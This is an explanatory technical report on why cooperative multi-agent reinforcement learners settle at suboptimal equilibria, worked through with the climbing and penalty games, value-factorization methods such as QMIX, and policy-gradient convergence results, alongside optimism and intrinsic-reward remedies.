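# Suboptimal Equilibria in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning, and How Optimism and Intrinsic Rewards Are Used to Escape Them

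## Shared rewards, joint policies and equilibria

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as warehouse robots or video game characters, learn by trial and error to do a task together. At each step every agent chooses an action, and all the agents receive the same numerical reward, whatever each contributed. Over many repetitions, each agent shifts towards the behaviour that has brought more reward. Although the agents have no conflict of interest, they often settle on joint behaviour that brings some reward but much less than they could get, because no agent can increase the reward by changing its own behaviour alone.

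In the cooking game Overcooked, two players collect onions, drop them into pots, fetch plates and deliver the dishes as fast as they can. In *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained teams on six kitchen layouts. On one layout, HAPPO, a standard algorithm that updates the agents one after another, kept producing teams in which only one player delivers. These teams served food, but more slowly than a team trained with the paper's own method, in which both players learned to rotate through the kitchen in a circle. Zhao and colleagues suspect, but do not show, that the slower teams were stuck in the sense above. A kitchen has too many situations for anyone to check by hand every change that one player might make, which is why researchers do so much of their thinking on very small games.

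Teams of language models that train on a shared reward have a related problem. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists free-riding, in which one model contributes almost nothing but receives equal credit, among the recurring failures in published systems. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (2025) traces such "lazy agents" to the loss function of one training method. Since laziness can have this other cause, a team with a lazy agent is not necessarily at a poor equilibrium.

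### Joint policies and Nash equilibria

Let s be the state of the environment and a_i the action of agent i. The joint action a = (a_1, …, a_n) consists of all the agents' actions. In a shared-reward game, also called a cooperative or common-payoff game, every agent receives the same reward r(s, a). Agent i's policy π_i gives the probability of each of its actions in each state, and the joint policy π consists of all the agents' policies. Its value J(π) is the expected sum of rewards, usually discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 so that later rewards count for less.

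Each agent draws its action separately, so the probability of a joint action is a product:

π(a | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) × … × π_n(a_n | s)

Agents that choose actions independently can get stuck at a suboptimal equilibrium because their joint policy is a product of their individual policies. *Finite-Sample Convergence in Networked Average Reward MARL* (2026) gives a two-agent example in which the team earns 2 if both agents play a, 1 if both play b, and 0 otherwise. A single controller that picked joint actions with probabilities x would earn 2x_aa + x_bb, which is linear in x and so has no suboptimal local maximum. Two separate agents that play a with probabilities p and q earn 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). When both always play b, they earn 1, and if one of them starts to play a with probability p, the team's reward drops to 1 − p. If both play a with the same probability t, the team earns 1 − 2t +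 3t², which exceeds 1 only when t is above two thirds.

A joint policy π* is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. Writing π_−i for the policies of everyone except agent i, the condition is

J(π_i*, π_−i*) ≥ J(π_i′, π_−i*) for every agent i and every alternative policy π_i′.

A suboptimal equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose value is lower than that of the best joint policy. *Decentralized Diffusion Policy Learning for Enhanced Exploration in Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the Nash gap of a joint policy as the largest gain any one agent could make by changing only its own policy. The gap is zero exactly at the equilibria, including suboptimal ones.

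### The climbing game and the penalty game

Two games from *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) have served as test cases ever since. Each game has one state and two agents, with three actions per agent. Agent 1 picks the row of a payoff table, agent 2 picks the column, and both receive the payoff in that cell.

The climbing game:

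| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The penalty game, where k is zero or negative:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **C** | k | 0 | 10 |

The layout of these tables varies between papers. For instance, *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) shows the climbing game with the 11 in the bottom left corner.

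A pure joint policy is one in which each agent always plays one action, and so it corresponds to a cell. Agent 1 can move the team up and down within a column, agent 2 can move it left and right within a row, and a cell is therefore an equilibrium when its payoff is the largest in both its column and its row. In the climbing game:

- (A, A) pays 11. Either agent that leaves alone brings the team to −30 or 0, so this is an equilibrium.
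- (B, B) pays 7. Agent 1 could reach −30 or 0, and agent 2 could reach −30 or 6. This is an equilibrium too.
- (B, C) pays 6. Agent 1 has nothing better in column C, but agent 2 can switch to B and earn 7.
- (C, C) pays 5. Agent 2 has nothing better in row C, but agent 1 can switch to B and earn 6.

In each of the five remaining cells, where the reward is 0 or −30, at least one agent can gain by switching alone, so the only pure equilibria are the cells with rewards of 11 and 7. If the agents start at 5 and improve the reward one switch at a time, they move to 6, then to 7, and stop there. To get from 7 to 11, both must switch to A together, which raises the reward by 4. If only one switches, the reward falls by 37, to −30.

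*SCC-rFMQ Learning in Cooperative Markov Games with Continuous Actions* (2018) lists only the game's two pure equilibria, (A, A) and (B, B). There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each agent plays A with probability 5/16 and C with probability 11/16. Against this policy, A and C each earn 55/16, about 3.4, and B earns less. Training is unlikely to stay there, because if one agent plays A slightly more or less often, the other has a strictly better choice.

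Zhao and colleagues had teams play the game for 25 steps per episode. Their method earned a return of 275, or 11 per step, while the standard algorithms MAPPO and HAPPO earned 175, or 7 per step. A third, HATRPO, averaged 150, or 6 per step. The cell with a reward of 6 is not an equilibrium, so the average may mix runs that ended in different cells, or the agents may still have been improving when training stopped.

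The penalty game has three pure equilibria for every permitted value of k: two corners with a reward of 10 and the centre with a reward of 2. The value of k sets the penalty for a mismatch, which strongly affects learning. With k = 0, all three standard algorithms that Zhao and colleagues tested earned the full 250 over 25 steps, but with k = −25 or lower they earned 50, the total from playing the centre at every step. Unlike the climbing game, the penalty game has two equally good best equilibria, so agents trained in different teams may fail to coordinate. If an agent from a team that settled on (A, A) is paired with one from a team that settled on (C, C), they receive k, even though both original teams played optimally.

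### Why the best is an equilibrium and an equilibrium need not be the best

The best joint policy of a shared-reward game is always a Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves this by contradiction. Suppose one agent could gain by changing only its own policy. Since all agents receive the same reward, the new joint policy would have a higher value than the best one, which is impossible.

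Not every equilibrium is optimal, and the shortfall can be arbitrarily large. Suppose two agents each choose action 0 or 1, and the team earns 0 at (0, 0), K at (1, 1), and −P when the actions differ, where K and P are positive. If either agent alone switches from (0, 0), the team earns −P, so (0, 0) is an equilibrium. It earns K less than the optimum, and K can be any positive number.

Even a tiny P can hold the agents at (0, 0), because an agent that moves alone is certain to lose, however large the prize for moving together. The same tension appears in the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a hare alone. We therefore cannot tell how well a team does from a report that it "converged to a Nash equilibrium".

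### How the agents learn

Most of the algorithms in this field belong to one of two families. Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow if an agent takes action a in state s. After each step, with reward r and next state s′, it moves the estimate part of the way towards what happened:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each update moves the estimate. In a game with one state and no future rewards, the rule simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]. Suppose α = 0.1 and the estimate for action A in the climbing game starts at 0. A payoff of −30 lowers the estimate to −3, and a payoff of 11 the next time raises it only to −1.6. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate would never find out whether the others had improved, so it needs a rule for exploring. The most common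 is epsilon-greedy, which takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and a random action with probability ε. Claus and Boutilier instead used Boltzmann exploration, which makes actions with higher estimates more likely to be chosen.

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust the parameters of the policy, usually a neural network, so that actions that turned out better than expected become more likely and those that turned out worse become less likely. The advantage measures how much better or worse an action is than expected. Huh and Mohapatra (2023) define it in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the average value of the state under the current policies. In practice, a second network, the critic, learns V, and the algorithm estimates the advantage from the errors r + γV(s′) − V(s) over the steps that follow. If a team earns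 5 on average and then 7 on some step, the estimated advantage of the action taken is 2. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual method of this kind, also limits how much one update can change the policy.

Either family can run in a team unchanged. In independent learning, each agent applies a single-agent algorithm to its own actions and the shared reward, and treats its teammates as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán states that this is sound only while the teammates' policies stay fixed. The agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem, whose solution is its best response to them. The condition fails when the teammates are learning too, because the value an independent learner assigns to an action is an average over what its teammates are currently doing, and that average shifts as they change.

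Centralised training with decentralised execution lets the algorithm use more information during training than the agents have when they act. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines this broadly, allowing training to use any information that is unavailable during execution, such as the other agents' policies or an estimate of the joint value. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each agent acts on its own observation o_i through a policy π_i(a_i | o_i), while a central critic, used only in training, may evaluate V(s) or Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N). MAPPO follows this design by applying PPO with one policy per agent and a central V. QMIX, a Q-learning method, instead learns a joint value composed of one value per agent.

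Centralized information does not by itself let a team escape a poor equilibrium. In *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), teams with centralized critics and teams with decentralized ones both ended at a suboptimal joint action in the climbing game, in experiments with 50 runs per method. The centralized critic had information about joint actions, but the agents' separate policies could not use it effectively.

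### What "optimistic" means, and what a bonus is

Remedies for a stuck team often carry the label "optimistic", and the word has more than one meaning.

An agent that is optimistic about its teammates judges an action by the reward it yields when they play well, and ignores or gives less weight to its bad outcomes. In the climbing game, agent 1 would then rate each action by the highest payoff in its row, which is 11 for A, 7 for B and 5 for C. This is meant to counter relative overgeneralization, in which an agent prefers an action with a high payoff averaged over its teammates' current behaviour to the action that belongs to the best joint action. In the penalty game the ratings are 10, 2 and 10, so optimism steers the agents away from the centre but doesn't determine which corner they should both choose.

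Optimism about the unknown, which comes from single-agent learning, means overrating states or actions that an agent has tried little, so that it tries them. This addresses missing data, but an agent can have tried A in the climbing game a thousand times and still rate it too low because its partner was playing B. Zhao and colleagues ran two general exploration methods, MAVEN and NA-MAPPO, on the climbing game, and both stopped at a reward of 7 per step. Exploration can still help with the problem. A third method, CMAE, which counts visits to states, matched their optimistic learner on a box-pushing task with a penalty for pushing out of step.

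"Optimistic gradient" methods share only a name with the optimism discussed in this report, which does not cover them further. Garrido-Merchán lists them among the algorithms for solving zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. They add a look-ahead correction to each gradient step to stop the players from circling around the solution.

The usual way to put optimism about the unknown into practice is to pay for it. The reward from the task is the extrinsic reward. An intrinsic reward is an extra one that the learning algorithm computes itself, for example for novelty or for influence on a teammate, and the agents train on the sum:

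r_total = r_extrinsic + β × r_intrinsic

The bonus weight β sets how much the extra term counts. Exploration bonus is the broader name for any term that makes under-explored choices more attractive, whether the algorithm adds it to the reward, as here, or to a value estimate. For example, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) rewards each agent based on the learned travel time between its current state and the nearest state it has already visited in the episode. The paper also points out that agents exploring independently can disrupt coordination they have already achieved. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) notes that bonuses computed separately for each agent often lead to redundant exploration.

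In the climbing game, suppose the team plays (B, B) and an agent that tries A receives an intrinsic reward of 1, weighted by β. Switching alone then gives that agent −30 + β, against 7 for staying, so switching is immediately better only if β exceeds 37, more than three times the best payoff in the game. Adding the bonus to the task reward also changes the game. When each agent receives its own bonus, the agents no longer share one reward, and an equilibrium of the total reward need not be an equilibrium of the task.

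## Why value learners come to avoid the best joint action

An independent learner estimates an action's value by averaging over its teammates' actions, which are almost random early in training. In the climbing game, these early averages lead both agents to avoid the best joint action, which has a reward of 11.

### The climbing game against a random teammate

Suppose the teammate plays each of its three actions a third of the time. When the row agent plays A, it earns 11, −30 and 0 equally often, which averages −6.33. The other averages follow in the same way:

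| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent** | −6.33 | −5.67 | 1.67 |
| **Column agent** | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 |

Both agents come to prefer C, so the team starts at the cell with a reward of 5. From there, switches by one agent at a time raise the reward only to 7.

This is relative overgeneralization, which *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as agents adapting too cautiously to noisy or misaligned partners. The estimates are accurate, since A is worth −6.33 against a random teammate, so more data of the same kind would not change them.

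If the teammate plays A with probability p and B otherwise, A is the best reply only when the teammate already plays it most of the time. The row agent earns an average of 11p − 30(1 − p) = 41p − 30 from A, 7 − 37p from B and 0 from C, so A is best once p exceeds 30/41, about 0.73. The column agent needs a higher p because it earns 6 from C whenever the row agent plays B. A is best for the column agent when 41p − 30 exceeds 6 − 6p, which requires p above 36/47, about 0.77.

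If the teammate plays C instead of B when it doesn't play A, a 5/16 (about 0.31) probability of it playing A is enough for either agent to prefer A. The threshold is therefore highest when the teammate's alternative is B, the action the team ends up playing. An epsilon-greedy teammate that has settled on B and explores with ε = 0.1 plays A about 3% of the time.

### Claus and Boutilier's experiments

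Claus and Boutilier asked whether agents would do better if they could see each other's actions. They compared independent learners with joint-action learners, which keep a separate value for every cell of the payoff table and count how often the teammate has chosen each action. A joint-action learner then rates its own action a_i by

EV(a_i) = Σ Q(a_i, a_−i) × Pr(a_−i),

where the sum runs over the teammate's actions a_−i and Pr is their observed frequency. If the row agent knows the climbing game's payoffs perfectly and has seen its teammate play at random, this formula gives −6.33, −5.67 and 1.67, the averages an independent learner arrives at.

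The first experiment used a two-action game in which the agents receive a reward of 10 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Over 100 trials of 50 plays each, both kinds of learner coordinated quickly, and the joint-action learners did only slightly better. The agents reached each of the two equilibria in about half of the trials.

The second experiment varied the penalty k in the penalty game from 0 to −100, again with 100 trials per setting. The nearer k was to 0, the more often the agents reached one of the corners, where the reward is 10. At −100, Claus and Boutilier considered convergence to the centre, where the reward is 2, virtually assured. With a teammate that acts at random, A and C each average (10 + k)/3 and B averages 2/3, so A and C look better only when k is above −8. Individual runs can still reach a corner when k is lower, since a few lucky matches may raise the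 estimated value of A or C.

In the climbing game, Claus and Boutilier started Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 10,000, which makes the first choices nearly random, and lowered it over time. The agents first settled on (C, C), then the row agent moved to B, and then the column agent did too.

Claus and Boutilier also stated a convergence theorem for both kinds of learner. It requires that the learning rate shrink at a suitable pace, every agent try every action infinitely often, and the probability of choosing an action other than the one with the highest estimate fall to zero. Under these conditions, the probability that the agents are playing a pure equilibrium tends to 1. The theorem does not guarantee that they reach the best equilibrium, and the required decline in exploration makes each later switch slower. A joint-action learner at (B, B) may have the value 11 in its table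 and still stay, because it expects its teammate to keep playing B.

### Five difficulties for independent learners

Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, sorted the reasons why such teams fail into five difficulties.

Pareto-selection is the problem of choosing between several best equilibria, such as the two corners of the penalty game, when combining actions from different equilibria gives a lower reward. Non-stationarity means that the value of an agent's action changes as its teammates learn. Stochasticity is noise in the task itself. In one version of the climbing game, (B, B) gives a reward of 14 or 0 with equal probability, which still averages 7. An agent that receives 0 for playing B cannot tell whether it was unlucky or its teammate played a different action.

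The fourth difficulty, which Matignon and colleagues call alter-exploration, is that one agent's exploration adds noise to the rewards of all the others. If each of n agents explores with probability ε, the chance that at least one explores in a given step is 1 − (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.1, this is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten.

Exploration can break up a team that has already found the best joint action. Suppose both agents in the climbing game play A, except when they explore, at rate ε. The column agent's average reward is then 11 − 17.3ε for A and 3.7ε for C, so C is better when ε is above about 0.52. Even with much less exploration, a single bad outcome may be enough if the learning rate is high. With a learning rate of 0.3, if the row agent tries B once while the column agent plays A, the column agent's estimate of A drops from 11 to −1.3, which is below the reward of 0 for playing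 C against A. If the column agent now plays C, the row agent's best reply is B, and the team can end up at (B, B), with a reward of 7.

The fifth difficulty is the shadowed equilibrium, a term that Matignon and colleagues took from Fulda and Ventura (2007) and defined formally. An equilibrium π̄ is in the shadow of another joint policy π̂ if, for some agent i and some policy π_i,

J(π_i, π̄_−i) < min over j and π_j of J(π_j, π̂_−j).

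In other words, π̂ shadows π̄ when the worst payoff after one agent leaves π̄ is lower than the worst payoff after one agent leaves π̂. In the climbing game, the payoff can fall to −30 when one agent leaves (A, A) or (B, B), but never below 0 when one agent leaves (C, C). So (C, C) shadows both equilibria, although it isn't an equilibrium itself.

An equilibrium can be shadowed without causing relative overgeneralization, because shadowing depends only on the payoffs, while relative overgeneralization also depends on how agents learn. In the penalty game, the centre shadows both corners for every negative k. With k = −1, however, a random teammate makes each corner action worth 3 on average and the centre action only 0.67, so the learners initially favour the optimal corners.

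How exploration declines also matters a great deal. Matignon and colleagues ran independent Q-learners with Boltzmann exploration on the penalty game with k = −100. They started at a temperature of 5,000, multiplied it by a fixed factor after each play, and counted how many of 1,000 trials, each 3,000 plays long, ended at a best joint action:

| Decay factor | Trials ending at a best joint action |
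|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 61.7% |
| 0.995 | 84% |
| 0.997 | 96.6% |
| 0.998 | 73.4% |

With a decay factor of 0.9, the temperature falls below 1 after about 80 plays, and the agents commit to whatever their first estimates favour. With 0.998, it is still about 12 at the end of the trial, and the agents are still exploring. With the right schedule, agents can therefore overcome the penalty that seemed to Claus and Boutilier to make failure certain, but Matignon and colleagues found that schedule by trial and error. On the climbing game, independent Q-learning reached 11 in only 16% of 500 trials, even with the best settings they found.

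More agents and noisier rewards make tuning harder. In a version of the penalty game for larger teams, tuned independent Q-learners found a best joint action in every trial with two to five agents when rewards were fixed. When the reward for the safe equilibrium was random, they succeeded in 100% of trials with two agents and 98% with three, but only 6% with four and 10% with five.

A penalty for failing to coordinate can also discourage an earlier choice. Matignon and colleagues tested a game, due to Boutilier, in which one agent's first action leads either to a safe reward of 7 or to a second state where the agents must match their actions to earn more. With no penalty for a mismatch, independent Q-learners always took the better route. With a penalty of −100 and each agent exploring 5% of the time, they took the better route in 6% of 200 trials and the safe reward in the rest. Mismatches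 lower the value of the second state, so the first agent learns not to go there.

### Why centralised training can fail as well

An algorithm with centralised training could in principle learn that (A, A) gives a reward of 11, but the agents still have to act separately. QMIX and a related method, VDN, therefore build their joint value, Q_tot, from one value per agent. VDN adds the agents' values, while QMIX combines them with a mixing network in which Q_tot never falls when any agent's value rises. Under either rule, if each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the resulting joint action has the highest Q_tot.

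The drawback of this convenience is that an agent's ranking of its actions cannot depend on what its teammates do. In the climbing game, no single ranking works for the row agent, which should rank A first if its teammate plays A, and B first if its teammate plays B or C.

In the climbing game, neither VDN nor QMIX clearly beat independent Q-learning in the benchmark by Papoudakis and colleagues. Averaged over five runs, independent Q-learning earned 195 out of a possible 275 over 25 steps, while VDN and QMIX each earned 175. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, they are consistent with independent Q-learning earning 11 per step in two runs, 7 in one and 5 in two, and with VDN and QMIX each earning 11 in one run, 7 in two and 5 in two. Five runs are too few to rank the three methods. In the penalty game with k = −25 or lower, all three ended at the joint action in the centre of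 the payoff matrix.

A game introduced by Son, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *QTRAN*, shows the failure more clearly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

*Optimistic ε-Greedy Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that QMIX estimated the value of the best joint action, (A, A), as −7.76 instead of 8. QMIX also assigned −7.76 to every other joint action that includes A, and values between 0.01 and 0.04 to the remaining four. The agents therefore avoided A and earned 0.

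VDN goes wrong here for the same reason as an independent learner. When every cell is sampled equally often, the sum of two values that best fits the payoffs ranks each agent's actions by their average payoff against a random teammate. That average is −5.33 for A and −4 for B and C. After 20,000 steps of fully random play in Son and colleagues' experiment, one VDN agent preferred C and the other preferred B.

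QMIX is more flexible, but if both agents rank A lowest, its estimate for (A, A) still cannot be higher than the other estimates in its row and column. The best fit gives all five cells their average, (8 − 48)/5 = −8, for a total squared error of 320. If both agents rank A highest, QMIX can fit the 8 exactly, but its estimates for the four cells with reward −12 must be at least as high as those for the four cells with reward 0. The best fit then gives these eight cells their average, −6, for an error of 288.

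The ranking that finds the best pair therefore fits this table better. *Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) presents the game as one where even the fit with the least error, weighting every cell equally, picks the wrong pair, but the errors above show otherwise. Yet with fully random play, the QMIX network of Son and colleagues estimated the best pair at −8.08, close to the −8 of the worse fit. This is probably because early averages rank A lowest, and from that ranking small improvements lead towards the worse fit rather than the better one.

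In other games, even the best monotone fit fails to select the best joint action. *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Tao, Wang et al., 2026) changes the payoff of (B, B) to 3 and of (C, C) to 5. The best monotone fit then selects (C, C), with a mean squared error of 36.22, while the best one that selects (A, A) has an error of 45.56.

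### How sampling frequency weights the fit

All of these fits count every cell equally, which seldom happens in training. A method such as QMIX stores its experience in a replay buffer and fits Q_tot to samples from it, so a joint action that the team takes often appears often in the loss. Zhang and colleagues write the resulting objective as

Σ_a π(a | τ) [Q_tot(τ, a) − y]²,

where τ is what the agents have observed and done so far, y is the target value, and π(a | τ) is the probability that the exploring team takes joint action a. The weight is a product of the agents' separate probabilities, so how well the fit represents one agent's action depends on how its teammates explore.

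In the game with the 8, the correct ranking has the smaller error only if the team samples (A, A) at least 0.88 times as often as each other cell. If the team has settled on (B, B) and each agent explores with ε = 0.3, each agent plays A 10% of the time and B 80% of the time. The team then samples (A, A) in 1% of steps, but (A, B) and (B, A) in 8% each. If both agents rank A lowest, the fitted value of (A, A) is about −10.9, compared with −8 under equal sampling. As the team plays A less often, (A, A) counts less in the loss. Zhang and colleagues address this with an optimistic exploration rule that tries promising actions more often. Uneven sampling cannot be the whole cause, since QMIX also failed when Son and colleagues made play completely random.

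The same avoidance appears in larger tasks. In the predator-prey game of Son and colleagues, agents on a grid earn a reward of 1 when at least two of them catch a prey together and lose P when one catches it alone. With two agents and P = 0.5, agents trained with VDN and QMIX learned to hunt, though more slowly than those trained with QTRAN, the method Son and colleagues proposed. With four agents and penalties of 1.0 and 1.5, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

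### Stable points in value factorization

Several later methods try to repair QMIX by treating the team's current choice, the joint action with the highest Q_tot, differently from other joint actions. One of them, Weighted QMIX, gives full weight to the current choice and to any joint action that seems better, and a smaller weight α to all others. Rashid and colleagues state a theorem that, in an idealised version of the method, some positive α always recovers the best joint action.

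Tao and colleagues examine the case where the current choice is not the best joint action, as is usual early in training. The current choice determines the weights used in the fit, and the fit produces a new choice. A joint action is a stable point if this cycle, starting from that action, can lead back to it. It is strongly stable if every best fit leads back to it, and weakly stable if only some do.

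They find that the best joint action need not be a stable point of Weighted QMIX for any α, which contradicts the theorem. A smaller example shows how this can happen:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 4 | −10 |
| **B** | 3 | 2 |

Suppose the team currently chooses (A, A), which has weight 1, and every other cell has weight α. A fit that ranks A first for the row agent must estimate (A, B) at least as high as (B, B). It puts both at −4, which gives a weighted squared error of 72α. A fit that ranks B first only has to estimate (B, A) at least as high as (A, A), which gives an error below α. Whatever the value of α, the second fit has the lower error, so the row agent leaves the best pair and the team's payoff drops from 4 to 3. With α = 0.1 the team then stays there, although the row agent could restore the payoff of 4 by changing only its own action. A team that learns through a factored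 value can get stuck at a joint action that is not even an equilibrium.

Two other methods that Tao and colleagues analyse, QPLEX and ResQ, can represent any table of joint values, but neither guarantees that a team will settle on the best joint action. In QPLEX the best joint action is stable, but so are some worse ones, and which one the team reaches depends on where it starts. In ResQ the best joint action is the only stable one, but only weakly, so a team can reach it and then move away. A method can guarantee success from any starting point only if the best joint action is strongly stable and no other joint action is even weakly stable.

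This is hard to achieve in a single fit, so Tao and colleagues fit the values in several rounds. After each round, they subtract the value of the joint action just chosen from every target and replace negative results with 0. In their game with payoffs of 8, 3 and 5, the first round chooses (C, C), which pays 5. In the second round, the target is 3 for (A, A) and 0 for every other cell. A monotone rule can represent this table exactly, so the team finds the best pair. In the third round, all targets are 0, and the procedure stops because it can no longer improve.

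The proof that each round improves on the previous one assumes a perfect fit and little enough exploration. In random games with three agents and five actions each, where only a few joint actions give a positive reward and a lone deviation is penalized, the multi-round method always found the best joint action, while QMIX earned little more than the smallest positive reward. With five agents and eight actions, rewards were too rare for the method to find reliably, though it still did better than the others. In a predator-prey task with eight agents, every method did well when there was no penalty for a lone capture. At a penalty of 5, the existing methods learned to avoid captures and earned about 0, while the multi-round method still caught prey.

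The method also needs more communication than VDN or QMIX, because each agent's network takes the team's choice from the previous round as input and the stopping test uses the central value network. The agents must therefore exchange information every time they act, which many teams with decentralised execution cannot do.

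## Why policy-gradient learners stop at a lower equilibrium

Policy-gradient learners climb: they make small changes to their policies that raise the team's reward. At many suboptimal equilibria, no small change raises it.

Peshkin, Kim and colleagues (2000) proved in *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* that when agents share a reward and simultaneously follow the gradient for their own parameters, they make the same updates as one controller climbing the gradient of the team's value J over all the parameters. This holds because the logarithm of a joint action's probability is a sum with one term per agent, and each agent's parameters appear only in its own term. Learning separately therefore does not explain why the team stops at a lower equilibrium. Where the agents end up depends on the shape of J and on where they start.

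### Strict equilibria as local optima

An equilibrium is strict if any agent that changes its policy alone lowers the reward. Peshkin and colleagues stated that every strict equilibrium is a local optimum for gradient ascent. Take the climbing game at (B, B), and let the two agents start to play A with probabilities p and q, leaving C aside. The team earns

J = 7 − 37p − 37q + 78pq.

Let p be the probability that one agent plays A and q the probability that its teammate does. If both are 1%, the terms for switching alone lower the expected return by 0.74, while the joint term raises it by only 0.0078. The gradient for p is −37 + 78q, which is negative until the teammate plays A about 47% of the time.

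The proof by Peshkin and colleagues has a gap. It assumes that the equilibrium lies inside the parameter space and infers that, because the value falls whenever one agent moves alone, it falls in every direction. Suppose one agent controls x, the other controls y, and the team earns 3xy − x² − y². At (0, 0), either agent lowers the team's earnings by moving alone, but if both move together so that x = y, the team earns x². *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018) proves that a continuum of games has equilibria of this kind.

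Zhang, Ren and Li (2021), in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, proved the statement for games with finitely many states and actions, where each policy is a table of action probabilities. When the agents in such a game share rewards, the strict equilibria are exactly the strict local maxima of the team's value. These equilibria are always pure, so they lie at corners of the policy space. If one agent alone shifts probability away from its equilibrium actions, the team's value falls in proportion to the probability moved.

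Policy-gradient learners usually do not get stuck at mixed equilibria. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) proves that, apart from degenerate cases, these equilibria are saddle points. At the climbing game's mixed equilibrium, if the two agents shift probabilities x and y from C to A, the expected reward changes by 16xy, so it rises when both shift toward A or both toward C.

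Learners may also escape an equilibrium that is not strict. Peshkin and colleagues tested a game in which the first agent chooses between a safe reward of 5 and a second state, where matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions earn −10. If the second agent acts fairly randomly, the first prefers the safe reward, and the second then has no reason to change. Their learners typically moved towards this equilibrium at first. But a softmax policy computes action probabilities from exponentials of its parameters, so no probability is ever exactly zero. The first agent therefore still entered the second state occasionally, which gave the second agent a small incentive to commit to one action. All 10 runs ended with a reward close to 10.

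Neural networks add another way to get stuck. Zhang, Ren and Li show that when policies are stored as tables of probabilities and every state has some chance of being visited, the points where the gradient gives no further improvement are exactly the Nash equilibria. Peshkin and colleagues show that with other parameterisations, some local optima are not equilibria, because an agent could do better with a distant setting of its own parameters that small steps do not reach.

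### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Zhang, Ren and Li prove that gradient ascent in a shared-reward game converges to a Nash equilibrium, which is not guaranteed to be optimal. Their bound on the number of steps grows with the sum of the agents' action counts. A central controller that chooses joint actions can provably find the best policy, but its bound grows with the product of the action counts. For ten agents with five actions each, the sum is 50 and the product is about 9.8 million.

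They also give a region around each strict equilibrium from which learning is certain to end at that equilibrium. The region's guaranteed size is tiny and depends on how much reward an agent loses by deviating alone. For the best pair in the climbing game, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, it covers only starting policies in which each agent plays A at least 99.86% of the time. The true region is larger, but the theorem does not give its size.

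Agents cannot rely on noise in their gradient estimates to move them out of a lower equilibrium. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods to Nash Equilibria* that policies starting near a strict equilibrium converge to it with high probability, even when agents estimate gradients from sampled episodes. With a small change to the algorithm, the policies reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates.

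Newer theorems assume that agents have less information, but they still measure how far the agents are from a Nash equilibrium, not from the optimum. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games* (Etesami, 2026) covers agents that see only their own realised costs and update at every step. It bounds the average Nash gap, which is zero at (B, B) in the climbing game.

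A price-of-anarchy bound does limit how bad an equilibrium can be. The price of anarchy is the value of a policy divided by the value of the best one, summed over agents. Chen, Zhang and Doan (2022), in *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient*, extended such bounds to games with many states. They assume that the game is (α, β)-smooth, meaning that for every pair of joint policies π and π′,

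Σ_i V_i(π′_i, π_−i) ≥ α V(π′) − β V(π),

where V_i is agent i's value and V is the sum over agents. The left side lets each agent in turn switch to its part of π′ while the others keep to π. If π is an equilibrium, none of these switches helps the agent making it, so the left side is at most V(π). Taking π′ to be the best policy then gives

V(π) ≥ α / (1 + β) × V(best).

In the earlier game, where the reward is 2 if both agents play a, 1 if both play b and 0 otherwise, the best constants are α = 1/2 and β = 1. Every equilibrium therefore has an expected reward of at least a quarter of the optimum. In the worst equilibrium, each agent plays a with probability 1/3, and the expected reward is a third of the optimum.

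The bound does not apply to the climbing game, where it would be most useful. Let π be (A, B), which has a payoff of −30, and let π′ be (A, A). When each agent alone switches to its action in π′, the payoffs are −30 and 11. These sum to −19, while the right side is 22α + 60β, so no positive constants satisfy the condition. Adding 30 to every payoff would remove the negative numbers, but it would also raise the ratio of the lower equilibrium's payoff to the higher one's from 7/11 to 37/41 without changing how the agents learn.

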